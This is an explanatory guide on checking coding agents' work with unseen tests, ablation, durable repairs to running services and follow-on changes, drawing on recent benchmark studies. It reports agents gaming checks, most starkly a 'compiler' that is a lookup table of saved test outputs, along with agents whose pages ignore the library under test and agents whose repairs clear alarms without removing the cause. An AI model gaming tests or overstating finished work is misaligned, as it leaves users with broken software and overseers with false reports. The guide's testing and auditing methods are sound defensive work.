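A one-off script needs none of these. For the sales report, which should run for years, the retailer could use a lock file, update it monthly and run a clean rebuild every week. It should apply urgent security fixes immediately. The team would rely on tests to catch problems caused by the monthly update, so it would first have to restore the replay of old orders that the agent skipped.

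The team should also save a copy of the last working container image. If the server fails on the same day as a rebuild, the retailer can start the saved copy and send the report while a developer finds a replacement for the missing package. The saved image keeps its old security flaws, so it needs an owner and a removal date like any other temporary fix.

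## Rerunning the work on new inputs and unseen tests

To find a fault like the one in the month-first date reader, a reviewer has to run the work on inputs and combinations of features that the agent didn't see. A clean rebuild can't expose such a fault because it only repeats the tests the agent already had.

A pass on tests the agent chose is weak evidence that its work is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of the language model Qwen3.6-27B and checked each patch as it stood when an agent-chosen test first passed. The patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent had run the test file containing those tests, and 60% of the time when it had run other project tests or only its own script. Hidden tests have gaps too. Rajan (2026) found in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that many benchmark tasks accept patches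 known to be incorrect.

### Five kinds of unseen test

The tests should come from the request and not from what the agent's code does.

| Test | Example for the sales report | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from the usual source | 50 reseller orders that the agent never saw | Special cases and rules that are too narrow | Rare inputs, and any type absent from the records |
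| Boundary values | 12.03.2026 and 13.03.2026; 29 February; a night with no orders | Mistakes at the edge of a range | Boundaries nobody thought of |
| Property-based tests | Any date written in the reseller's format and read back is unchanged | Odd inputs that a person wouldn't choose | Wrong answers that obey the rule |
| Combinations of features | A refund on an order from the new reseller | Features that work alone but not together | Combinations left out of the tests |
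| Removal of a component | Disable the new date reader and rerun the tests | Code that nothing uses, or that no test reaches | Whether the component gives right answers |

The month-first reader gets only the first of the two March dates wrong, so the dates lie on either side of a boundary. Combinations of features are hard to cover because their number grows quickly. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a tester should start with the combinations that users are most likely to try.

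Fresh inputs are most useful if the reviewer sets them aside before the agent starts and keeps them where the agent can't read them. Their expected answers should come from an independent record, such as the reseller's invoices.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for AI agents to write unseen tests. The auditing agent divides the request into small testable requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover. It then builds three copies of the project: one with the patch under review, one with a correct patch and one with neither. The last copy reveals any tests that pass without the new work. For each suspected fault, the agent writes a test that the correct patch passes and the patch under review fails. A separate agent reviews these tests and rejects any that check behaviour nobody requested.

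The procedure found at least one violated requirement in 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 pieces of work that had passed their benchmarks. In one task, an agent had to let programmers assign values to a list in reverse order. Its code worked when the values came from another list, the only case the benchmark tested. When used to reverse a list in place, the code read values it had just overwritten, so 1, 2, 3 became 1, 2, 1.

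The auditing agents searched for any violation they could find, however rare, so the 34.4% is not the chance that a user will meet a failure. Language models wrote and judged the tests, but each finding comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

Tests from one audit can be reused if the agent attempts the same task again. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues audited a random sample of attempts and ran the resulting tests on the rest. This approach found 72.4% of the faulty work at 15.4% of the cost.

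### Property-based tests

In a property-based test, the tester states a rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, would try many dates on this one:

```python
@given(st.dates(date(2020, 1, 1), date(2030, 12, 31)))
def test_reseller_date(d):
    text = d.strftime("%d.%m.%Y")
    assert parse_date(text) == d
```

The month-first reader fails as soon as the tool picks a date like 3 April. The metamorphic relations described earlier, such as shuffling the orders, also make good rules.

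Writing data and reading it back is a particularly useful check. In another task that Yao and colleagues audited, the benchmark checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The agent's code made the file smaller by cutting off the end, which left it unreadable. Decompressing the file and comparing its contents with the original would have revealed the damage.

A rule can also be too weak to catch an error. The agent's repair to the sales report satisfies the rule that the daily figures must add up to the total of all orders, even when it puts a March sale in April.

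*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with ordinary tests that use fixed examples. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both types of test for 16 faulty solutions to short programming problems. Each type exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13.

Several of the differences come from the range of inputs tested. Only the property-based tests showed that a function for Fibonacci numbers was too slow, because they went up to the 100th number while the examples stopped at the 35th. The examples caught a function that failed on zero and negative numbers, which the property-based tests missed because the model had restricted their inputs to 1 and above. A reviewer should check the range before trusting a passing result. Sixteen faults are too few to show which method is better in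 general.

The method also works on large programs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent's tests found 65 new bugs in ten programs, including compilers and databases, and the maintainers confirmed them all. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss. A specialised tool found 23 crashes in the compilers, while the agent's tests found 4, and there was no overlap between them. Some documented rules were hard to test because the program's output didn't show whether it had followed them.

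### SpecBench and combinations of features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often work that passes tests of single features fails tests that combine those features. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

For each task, the agent received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. Zhao and colleagues then ran an average of 93 held-out tests that combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately that it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification stated that people would use the features together, and the reference solution passed every test. The main measure was

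gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tried three strategies for choosing which draft the agent refined next, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated the gap.

The gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests was largest on long tasks. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Individual results varied widely around that trend (R² = 0.21), so a team can't predict its own project's gap from the number of lines.

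The most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe came from Codex, which had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" recognised each program and returned the saved output, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search strategy kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

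Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that the join had added.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the job. That goes too far, since combination tests are also harder, and even the real compiler had a gap of 10 points. Another of their experiments suggests that the gap has two separate causes. When they added combination tests to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once it had feedback. But the gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. A reviewer who finds such a gap can therefore try showing the agent some combination tests, but should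 keep others back to judge the result.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed every test in its developers' suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled over 97% of the valid combined programs, and nearly all its failures were invalid programs that it accepted, such as one that passed three values to a function that takes two. The developers' suite had not tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs. The equivalent test for the sales report is an order dated 31.02.2026, which the program should refuse.

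### Removing a component

Work can pass every test of its behaviour without containing the thing the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this by asking two agents to rebuild a table component for web pages. The original was written with React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the agents had to rebuild it with Angular, another toolkit, as a library that other programmers could reuse. Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

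A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser. A library displays nothing on its own, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to get its behaviour from the library. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. When the suite was available, the agents could see the tests' names and results but not their code.

| Condition | Tests passed, out of 222 |
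|---|---|
| Suite withheld | 148 to 189 |
| Suite available, with advice to treat it as an aid and not the goal | 221 or 222 in five runs; 161 in a run that never used it |
| Suite available, without that advice | 221 or 222 |

Access to the suite looks clearly beneficial on these scores, but Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demo page used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 11 runs that used the suite, the page relied on its own code for at least one of these functions, which the library either lacked or duplicated. This happened in all five GPT-5.5 runs and two of the six Claude runs. One of the GPT-5.5 runs delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

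To confirm this, the researchers replaced functions in the library with code that did nothing and reran the tests, a method called ablation. In 12 cases where the page appeared to ignore the library's version, the results didn't change. For example, all 29 tests of resizing still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In three comparison cases where the page did use the library, disabling the code reduced passes from 29 to 17, from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27.

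A programmer who added one of the unused library functions to a real page would rely on code that the 222 tests never checked. That code might work, but the near-perfect score is no evidence that it does.

The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. The scores with the suite withheld are less certain because those runs produced no demo pages, so the researchers had to write them. They estimate this affected each score by at most eight tests, too little to explain a difference of more than 30.

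To try this on other work, a reviewer can make a component named in the request return an error, then rerun the tests and use the program normally. If nothing changes, the next step is to search for calls to the component. There may be none, or the component may matter only in rare cases, like an alert about unreadable dates. Deleting code because the tests still pass is risky. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated this on 6,724 patches, removing any edit that the agent's own tests passed without. Only 57.5% of the removed edits were unnecessary.

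### When the unseen test is wrong

An unseen test can fail even though the work is sound. Suppose a tester expects an email saying "No orders" after a night without sales, but the agent's program sends nothing. If the request didn't mention such nights, the failure shows only that somebody needs to ask the sales team what it wants.

Published benchmarks contain many such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, and a review led by AI agents found 200 (27.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, other tests let incomplete work pass, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI explains that many of the tests came from real projects, whose developers had written them to check one particular solution.

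Tests written by AI have similar problems. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), a manual review found that only 56% of the bug reports from an agent's tests were valid. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checks, describes a study in which extra tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted. Inspection showed that only about half of the rejected programs were wrong.

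Four checks remove most false alarms and also expose tests that are too weak.

- Trace the test to a requirement. Write the sentence of the request that calls for the behaviour next to the test. If there is no such sentence and the behaviour isn't something the user plainly took for granted, ask the user before counting the failure.
- Run the test on a correct solution. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed on the correct patch. Everyday work seldom comes with a correct solution, but the old version of the program can serve for behaviour that shouldn't change, and a person can work out a few other answers by hand.
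- Repeat the run. A flaky test fails at random, for instance because it depends on a slow network. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* counts a set of tests only if it passes twice in a row with the same number of passes, which must be above zero.
- Make sure the test can fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing plausible wrong patches, such as one that hides an error or handles only the common case, and keeping the tests that reject them.

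Differential testing, which compares the agent's program with a correct one on the same inputs, needs the same care. Two good programs may order their results or word an error message differently. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers could confirm as wrong only 28.6% of the patches that differed from the correct one.

Two runs are too few to rule out a flaky test. A test that fails at random in a tenth of runs will pass twice in a row 81% of the time, but it has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. It helps to run the test repeatedly on both the agent's program and a correct one. If the correct program passes all 20 runs and the agent's fails three, the agent's code may have an intermittent fault, such as a result that depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

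Rerunning a faulty test in a better environment seldom helps. When *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reran 18 failed AI-written tests in accurate copies of the intended environment, none became usable, because the faults were in the tests.

### A decision after 6 failures in 50

Suppose an agent's program passes all 10 visible tests. A reviewer then generates 50 random inputs in the same mix as real use, and the program fails on 6. The reviewer confirms that each failure violates the request, recurs on a second run and doesn't occur with a correct solution.

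The estimated failure rate is 6/50, or 12%. The 10 visible tests don't belong in this calculation, because the agent could keep revising its work until they passed. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, Wilson's method, uses the observed rate p, the number of inputs n and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.12 and n = 50, the interval runs from 5.6% to 23.8%. Like the earlier bound for clean runs, it assumes a random sample, so it wouldn't hold if the reviewer deliberately chose difficult boundary values.

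The reviewer can accept the program if it will be used only once, to rename 200 scanned invoices, and it lists any it can't read so that a person can rename them. About 24 invoices would need renaming by hand, or 48 at the top of the interval. At two minutes each, that would take 48 to 96 minutes. Asking the agent for a repair is still worthwhile if checking the repair would take less time.

If the program processes payments and the company can tolerate at most one failure in 1,000, the reviewer should reject it. Even the low end of the interval is 56 times that limit, so testing more inputs first would waste time.

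The agent will probably need to see the six failures to repair the payment program, and those inputs then become visible tests, so the reviewer needs fresh inputs to judge the new version. By the calculation used earlier for 20 clean runs, the reviewer would need 2,995 payments without a failure to put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below one in 1,000.

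## Testing repairs to running systems

Agents also repair services that are already running, often by restarting a program or changing a setting rather than editing the code. An alarm signals a symptom, such as a crash or a rise in failed requests, and an agent can clear it without removing the cause. People still usually judge the repair successful when the alarm clears. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that a program that only keeps restarting things can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark.

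### How a quick repair hides the cause

Restarting a program frees memory and drops stuck connections, but the memory will fill up again if a fault in the code filled it. Raising the memory limit is the right repair if the program needs more memory and its use then levels off, but it only delays the failure if use keeps growing. Editing a setting by hand may remove the cause, but the correct value may then exist only on the live system.

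Many teams keep the intended settings of their systems in repository files, which a tool applies at each deployment. Configuration drift is a difference between the live system and this declared configuration. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift, lists manual hotfixes and emergency interventions among its causes. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) adds that engineers often tune or debug a system from a dashboard because it is quicker than deploying code for every trial. Many of these changes are sound, but the next deployment can erase them if nobody copies them back into the repository.

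### An example from alarm to recurrence

Suppose the nightly sales report gets its orders from an order server. The server uses 400 MB of memory after a restart, and a fault in its code adds about 100 MB a day. The declared limit is 1,000 MB, so the server crashes every six days. After the crash on 2 March, an agent restarts the server and raises the live limit to 2,000 MB. The alarm clears and the developer on call accepts the repair.

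| Date | Event | Memory in use | Live limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The server crashes; the agent restarts it and raises the limit | 1,000 MB, then 400 MB | 2,000 MB |
| 5 March | A developer deploys an unrelated change from the repository | 700 MB, then 400 MB | 1,000 MB |
| 11 March | The server crashes again, and the sales report has no orders | 1,000 MB | 1,000 MB |

The deployment on 5 March restored the old limit because the agent had never changed it in the repository. If the agent had, the server would still have crashed, but later. A lasting repair has to correct the code that fills the memory.

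### The acceptance procedure

1. Compare the live system with the declared configuration. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, the command `kubectl diff -f config/` lists most differences. Copy each live value that should stay into the repository, and undo the rest.
2. Redeploy from the repository. In the example, this brings back the 1,000 MB limit. Some tools ignore any live setting that the files don't mention, so a deployment to an empty copy of the system is a stricter test.
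3. Restart the service, even if the redeployment changed nothing. Some changes exist only in the memory of the running program.
4. Restore normal load. Remove any traffic limits or extra machines that were only for the emergency, and let any backlog clear. If you know what set off the fault, set it off again.
5. Watch the service for a period based on how often the fault used to recur.

Steps 2 to 4 can interrupt the service, so it is safer to try them on a copy first.

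If a fault recurs regularly, the developer should watch the system for slightly longer than the longest past interval between failures, which means about a week for the order server. The redeployment has to come before the watch, because an unrepaired server with a 2,000 MB limit would run for 16 days and pass, whereas it would crash on the sixth day under the old limit. A developer who tracks memory use can tell sooner whether the repair worked, because an unrepaired server will gain about 100 MB on the first day.

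Other faults occur at random. If a fault used to occur once every m days on average and the repair did nothing, the chance of t quiet days is e^(−t/m). Setting this equal to 5% gives

t = m × ln 20 ≈ 3m.

A fault that used to occur about once a week needs three weeks without a recurrence before the team treats it as repaired. One week without the fault is weak evidence, since that would happen 37% of the time without any repair. The team can deploy the repair during those three weeks, but it should keep the incident open until they end.

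### Failures that outlast their trigger

Clark and colleagues test agents on live applications in Kubernetes, such as a hotel-booking site, while simulated users send requests. The agent can read measurements and logs, and it can run commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis, then reports that the repair is finished. The 90 problems include wrong settings, buggy code, overload, operating-system faults and damaged disk sectors. Some runs also include harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting.

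A few of the problems are metastable failures, collapses that persist after their trigger is gone. In one, users send 3,000 requests a second to the hotel site, whose parts wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's replies and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries keep the site overloaded after the shortage ends.

The proper repair here includes a restart to clear the backlog of retries. According to Clark and colleagues, the agent must also address a cap on processor time or memory that left the application vulnerable. Agents usually found the faulty application setting but almost never found the cap, which produces no error message. They sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting. If the cap remained, the application would have had less capacity for the next surge.

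Each problem has its own program for testing the repair. The program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using both the success rate of users' requests and the state of the servers. This is stricter than waiting for an alert to clear. Clark and colleagues add that a metastable problem needs a check that keeps monitoring the system, to distinguish recovery from relapse. They don't say how long the monitoring should last, and their description of the check doesn't include a restart or redeployment.

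These are the results without the added disturbances:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair success after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 54.1% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 21.7% |

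Between 16% and 32% of each agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. In some cases, the agent corrected itself during the repair. In others, it recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without understanding the cause. A reviewer should be most suspicious of the second kind, because the agent can't explain why the fault should not return.

Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks. Newer models may do better.

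### Repairs among overlapping faults

Most benchmarks give the agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces about 60 faults over an hour, then adds no new ones for half an hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with as many as 11 at the peak. The agent gets a turn every two minutes to read the alerts and act, but it isn't told when a fault begins.

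The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. A repair counts only if the agent acted on an affected service before then, and the symptom check returned to healthy and stayed there until the removal. In the paper's worked example, an agent restarts a service and the symptom goes away but returns before the removal, so the repair does not count. If the symptom check never failed, the benchmark instead checks whether the agent corrected the faulty code or setting.

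Tian and colleagues describe two cases in which a service had been configured to run a bad image (the packaged copy of a program used to start a container). In both cases, the right repair was to roll back to the previous version.

- In an online shop, the fault began at minute 62. Keep-agent, which combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with a language model, rolled the service back at minute 65. The symptom check had recovered by minute 70 and stayed healthy until the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72.
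- In another shop, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two setting changes that didn't help and a third change that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It rolled the service back at minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the repair didn't count.

The second rollback might have held as well as the first, but it came too late for the benchmark to test this. The evidence that the first one held covers only about two minutes. If a real shop's repository still specified the bad image, the next deployment could bring the fault back after either rollback.

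No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A fixed table that matches each type of alert to an action, such as a rollback or restart, achieved that rate without using AI. The time limit and the number of faults make this a severe test, and Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models over the most capable ones. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed until the end, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full runs.

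### Benchmarks that try to make the fault return

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest recurrence test. After the agent finishes, it keeps normal traffic running for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then checks that the repair is still in place. An agent can't pass by emptying a queue or shutting off traffic.

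Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of agent and model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks. The best combination succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts. In 782 attempts (26%), the agent's change was in place when it declared the work finished but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. Some of those attempts also failed for other reasons, and the tasks target known weaknesses of agents, so the rate may be lower in everyday work.

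A correct repair can need more time or cleanup before the service recovers. In 672 attempts, the agent took every action in the reference solution and still failed. About half of these failed only because the service hadn't recovered, for instance because a backlog was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records.

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations on 12 tasks, some of which involve configuration drift. The repaired systems passed 91.5% of the checks that they worked and 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, such as after a restart. The two sets of checks cover different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how many working repairs later failed. In one network task, an agent could restore the connection by changing the live state but lose the repair at the next restart if it hadn't saved the setting.

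The table below also includes AIOpsLab, another earlier benchmark, whose pass rule and ITBench's come from Fu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What a repair must achieve | Test for recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | None stated |
| ITBench | The alert clears | None stated |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No restart described; a continued watch advised for metastable failures |
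| SRE-Marathon | The symptom check recovers before the fault's removal | A watch of a few minutes at most |
| InfraBench | The system passes the checks for its task | A restart in some tasks |
| Incident-Arena | The service stays healthy under load, with nothing changed outside the permitted scope | A restart or a repeated trigger |

None of these benchmarks is described as redeploying the system from its repository to judge a repair. This matters because when a program restarts, Kubernetes keeps a memory limit that someone has raised by hand, so a restart test would miss the drift in the order server. The watch periods are also far too short to reveal a crash that takes six days to recur.

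### A real case of drift

The agents' failures in these benchmarks happened in test systems, and the papers don't document a real outage that an agent caused by leaving a setting unrecorded. The closest real case is an incident at a university computing centre, which involved no agent but which Gao and colleagues later turned into a task. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity didn't match the one in a central registry, so clients couldn't get their data. Some agents that attempted the repair saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys that prove its identity.

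### Restoring service first

Someone who runs a live service might object that users can't wait for a developer to find the cause. Reliability engineers at Google count the minutes during which customers get poor service and track the average time to mitigation. The agent was right by that standard to restart the order server at once, but it made a mistake in treating the incident as finished.

Acting quickly can destroy evidence. In a database task, Gao and colleagues found that agents in 13 of the 18 combinations at least once opened the database before saving its log, which can erase the data needed for recovery. The agent should therefore save the order server's logs and, if time allows, a copy of the server's memory before restarting it.

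The restart and the raised limit can then remain as a temporary fix, on the conditions set out earlier, until a developer has corrected the memory fault and the server has passed the acceptance procedure. Software can help track such changes. Google's *AI in SRE* describes one system that reasons about incidents and another that carries out actions. A team with a similar setup could have the second system log every live change and open a task to copy it into the repository or undo it.

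## Making the next change on top of the agent's work

Most software that stays in use gets edited. The retailer may add another reseller or ask for revenue by region, and whoever makes the change will build on the agent's work. Tests of that work should therefore include a later edit, as long as the earlier requirement still applies.

Suppose a second reseller writes dates like 14-Mar-2026. An agent can add that format to the sales report's date reader if the reader is sound, but if the report has the special line for order 10482 instead, the next agent may just add another special line. The old error handler, which fills in today's date when the program can't read one, could also hide a failure. If the test for the new reseller uses an order dated today, it will pass even though the program hasn't read the date.

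### Running the same task from two versions

If a follow-on task fails, the agent's earlier code may be to blame, or the task may just be hard. To tell these apart, a tester can give the same task to the same agent twice, once on the agent's earlier code and once on a developer's version of the same work. The cost of building on the agent's code is then

cost = success rate on the developer's code − success rate on the agent's code.

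A single pair of runs is weak evidence because agents' results vary. If an agent completes a task half the time, two runs from identical code will give different results half the time. Two studies have therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### CodeThread

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a method for turning an ordinary benchmark task into two steps.

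1. The researchers empty the functions that the task's issue concerns, keeping only their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the functions should do, and an agent writes them again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test of existing behaviour and still fails every test for the issue.
4. The agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once on its own version and once on the original code.

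The 1,377 suitable tasks came from four benchmarks and covered ten programming languages. The filter in step 3 removed different tasks for each model, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of resolved issues rose or fell when the agent worked on its own code. The number of shared tasks for FeatBench comes from the paper, and the others are calculated from the paper's percentages.

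| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons and rose in three. The two small benchmarks provide weak evidence, since every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to a single task and GPT-5's 12.5-point fall on FeatBench amounts to two tasks. GLM's 13.1-point fall on SWE-bench Pro is more convincing because it amounts to 34 tasks. Each agent made only one attempt from each version, so some results would probably change on a second try.

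The result is clearer in the full set of runs, which includes tasks outside the shared subset. In 454 of roughly 2,550 pairs, the agent succeeded from one version and failed from the other. It failed only on agent code in 292 of these pairs (64.3%) and only on the developers' code in 162, so its overall success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on agent code. The pairs aren't independent, because the same tasks recur across models, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven split.

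### Changed validation and error handling

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the two kinds of split pair. The complexity and length of the agent's first version did not help. Changes to how a function validated its inputs or handled errors, such as hiding a failure that the original code reported, were a better predictor. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that the failure was on the agent's code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Larger follow-on edits on the agent's code and easier tasks also raised those odds.

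A language model labelled the changes in behaviour. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with the relevant classification in 48. Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation.

In one example, a web page written in TypeScript, the agent rebuilt a function and gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The existing tests still passed. In the follow-on task, the agent gave the same property to a new option, and all nine tests for the task failed because the dialog never appeared. In another example, written in Go, the agent's code didn't store a server's latest heartbeat (a regular signal that the server is running), so the code for the next task returned an empty date.

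Both functions were already wrong before the follow-on task, which exposed faults that the existing tests had missed. This may not explain most of the failures. A language model examined 262 failures on agent code and traced 54 (20.6%) to behaviour that the agent had changed in the first step. It classified 195 as unrelated to those changes, and nobody has established their causes.

### SWE-Maintain

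Pan and colleagues made the same comparison over longer sequences. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' preceding patches and once from its own. Each attempt is a new session, so the agent inherits only the code. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

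Both attempts at the first change start from identical code, so the 1.8-point difference between their results gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. On the later changes, agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse from their own code, and the average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

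The gap was 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. The table uses this stricter definition and groups the pairs by the state of the agent's code when the new task began.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
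| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes every earlier test, and the new task isn't already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

When the inherited code passed every earlier test, building on it had no measurable disadvantage. The 95% interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, which is consistent with anything from a negligible disadvantage to a moderate advantage.

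When the inherited code already failed an earlier test, the agent wasn't asked to fix that failure and rarely did. Part of the 21.9-point gap therefore comes from the stricter definition of success. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often on these pairs, so the old failures made the new work harder.

### Failures that were never successes

In many of these inherited failures, the earlier work had never done what was asked, so they were not brittle successes. On average, only about 43% of the agents' first changes passed their own hidden tests. Those were the only earlier tests when the second task began, so every failure inherited at that point came from a first change that had already failed them. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that failed first changes account for about four-fifths of the 1,349 pairs.

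In one such sequence, an agent working on a library for reading diffs had to add a function that accepts a diff as text. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. For the next task, the agent copied this method into another part of the library and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead of its own, it used their method and passed.

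Some of the inherited failures may be unfair to the agents. About 26% involved missing names or mismatched parameters, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some tests depend on the developers' own choices. But even when the tests failed only because the code gave wrong results, the agents' success rate on the new task was 4.4 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

Unfinished work can also hinder an agent that returns to the same task. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), five agents started from code that already contained earlier work on the task. On one benchmark, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started from clean code.

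### Work that passed first and failed later

The best available count of brittle successes in SWE-Maintain comes from the 647 pairs in which the agent's code passed every earlier test. In 38 of them (5.9%), the next step succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from the agent's. The reverse happened in 53 pairs. Because each starting point got only one attempt, some of the 38 failures were probably due to chance, and we can't tell from the count how many were due to the agent's code.

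One sequence of changes to CronTab, a program that reads schedules for recurring jobs, shows how such a failure can happen. An agent had to make the program work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers had defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only inside the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this request and the next one.

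Code added later in the project's history also used `xrange`. The agent's third task was to make the code accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined, an error unrelated to weekdays.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agent, because the people who wrote the later code used the developers' definition. If they had used the agent's version, they would probably have seen the error as soon as they ran their code on Python 3. The same failure could still occur in a real project if somebody merged code written before the agent's change.

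### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The average drop in agents' performance on agent code is similar in the two studies, at about 5 and 5.6 points. The results differ for agent code that had already passed its tests. All the agent code in CodeThread had passed, and agents still did worse on it. In SWE-Maintain, agents did at least as well on passing agent code as on the developers' code. Several differences in study design could explain this.

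| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent's earlier code had passed | The project's existing tests | Tests written or chosen for each earlier change |
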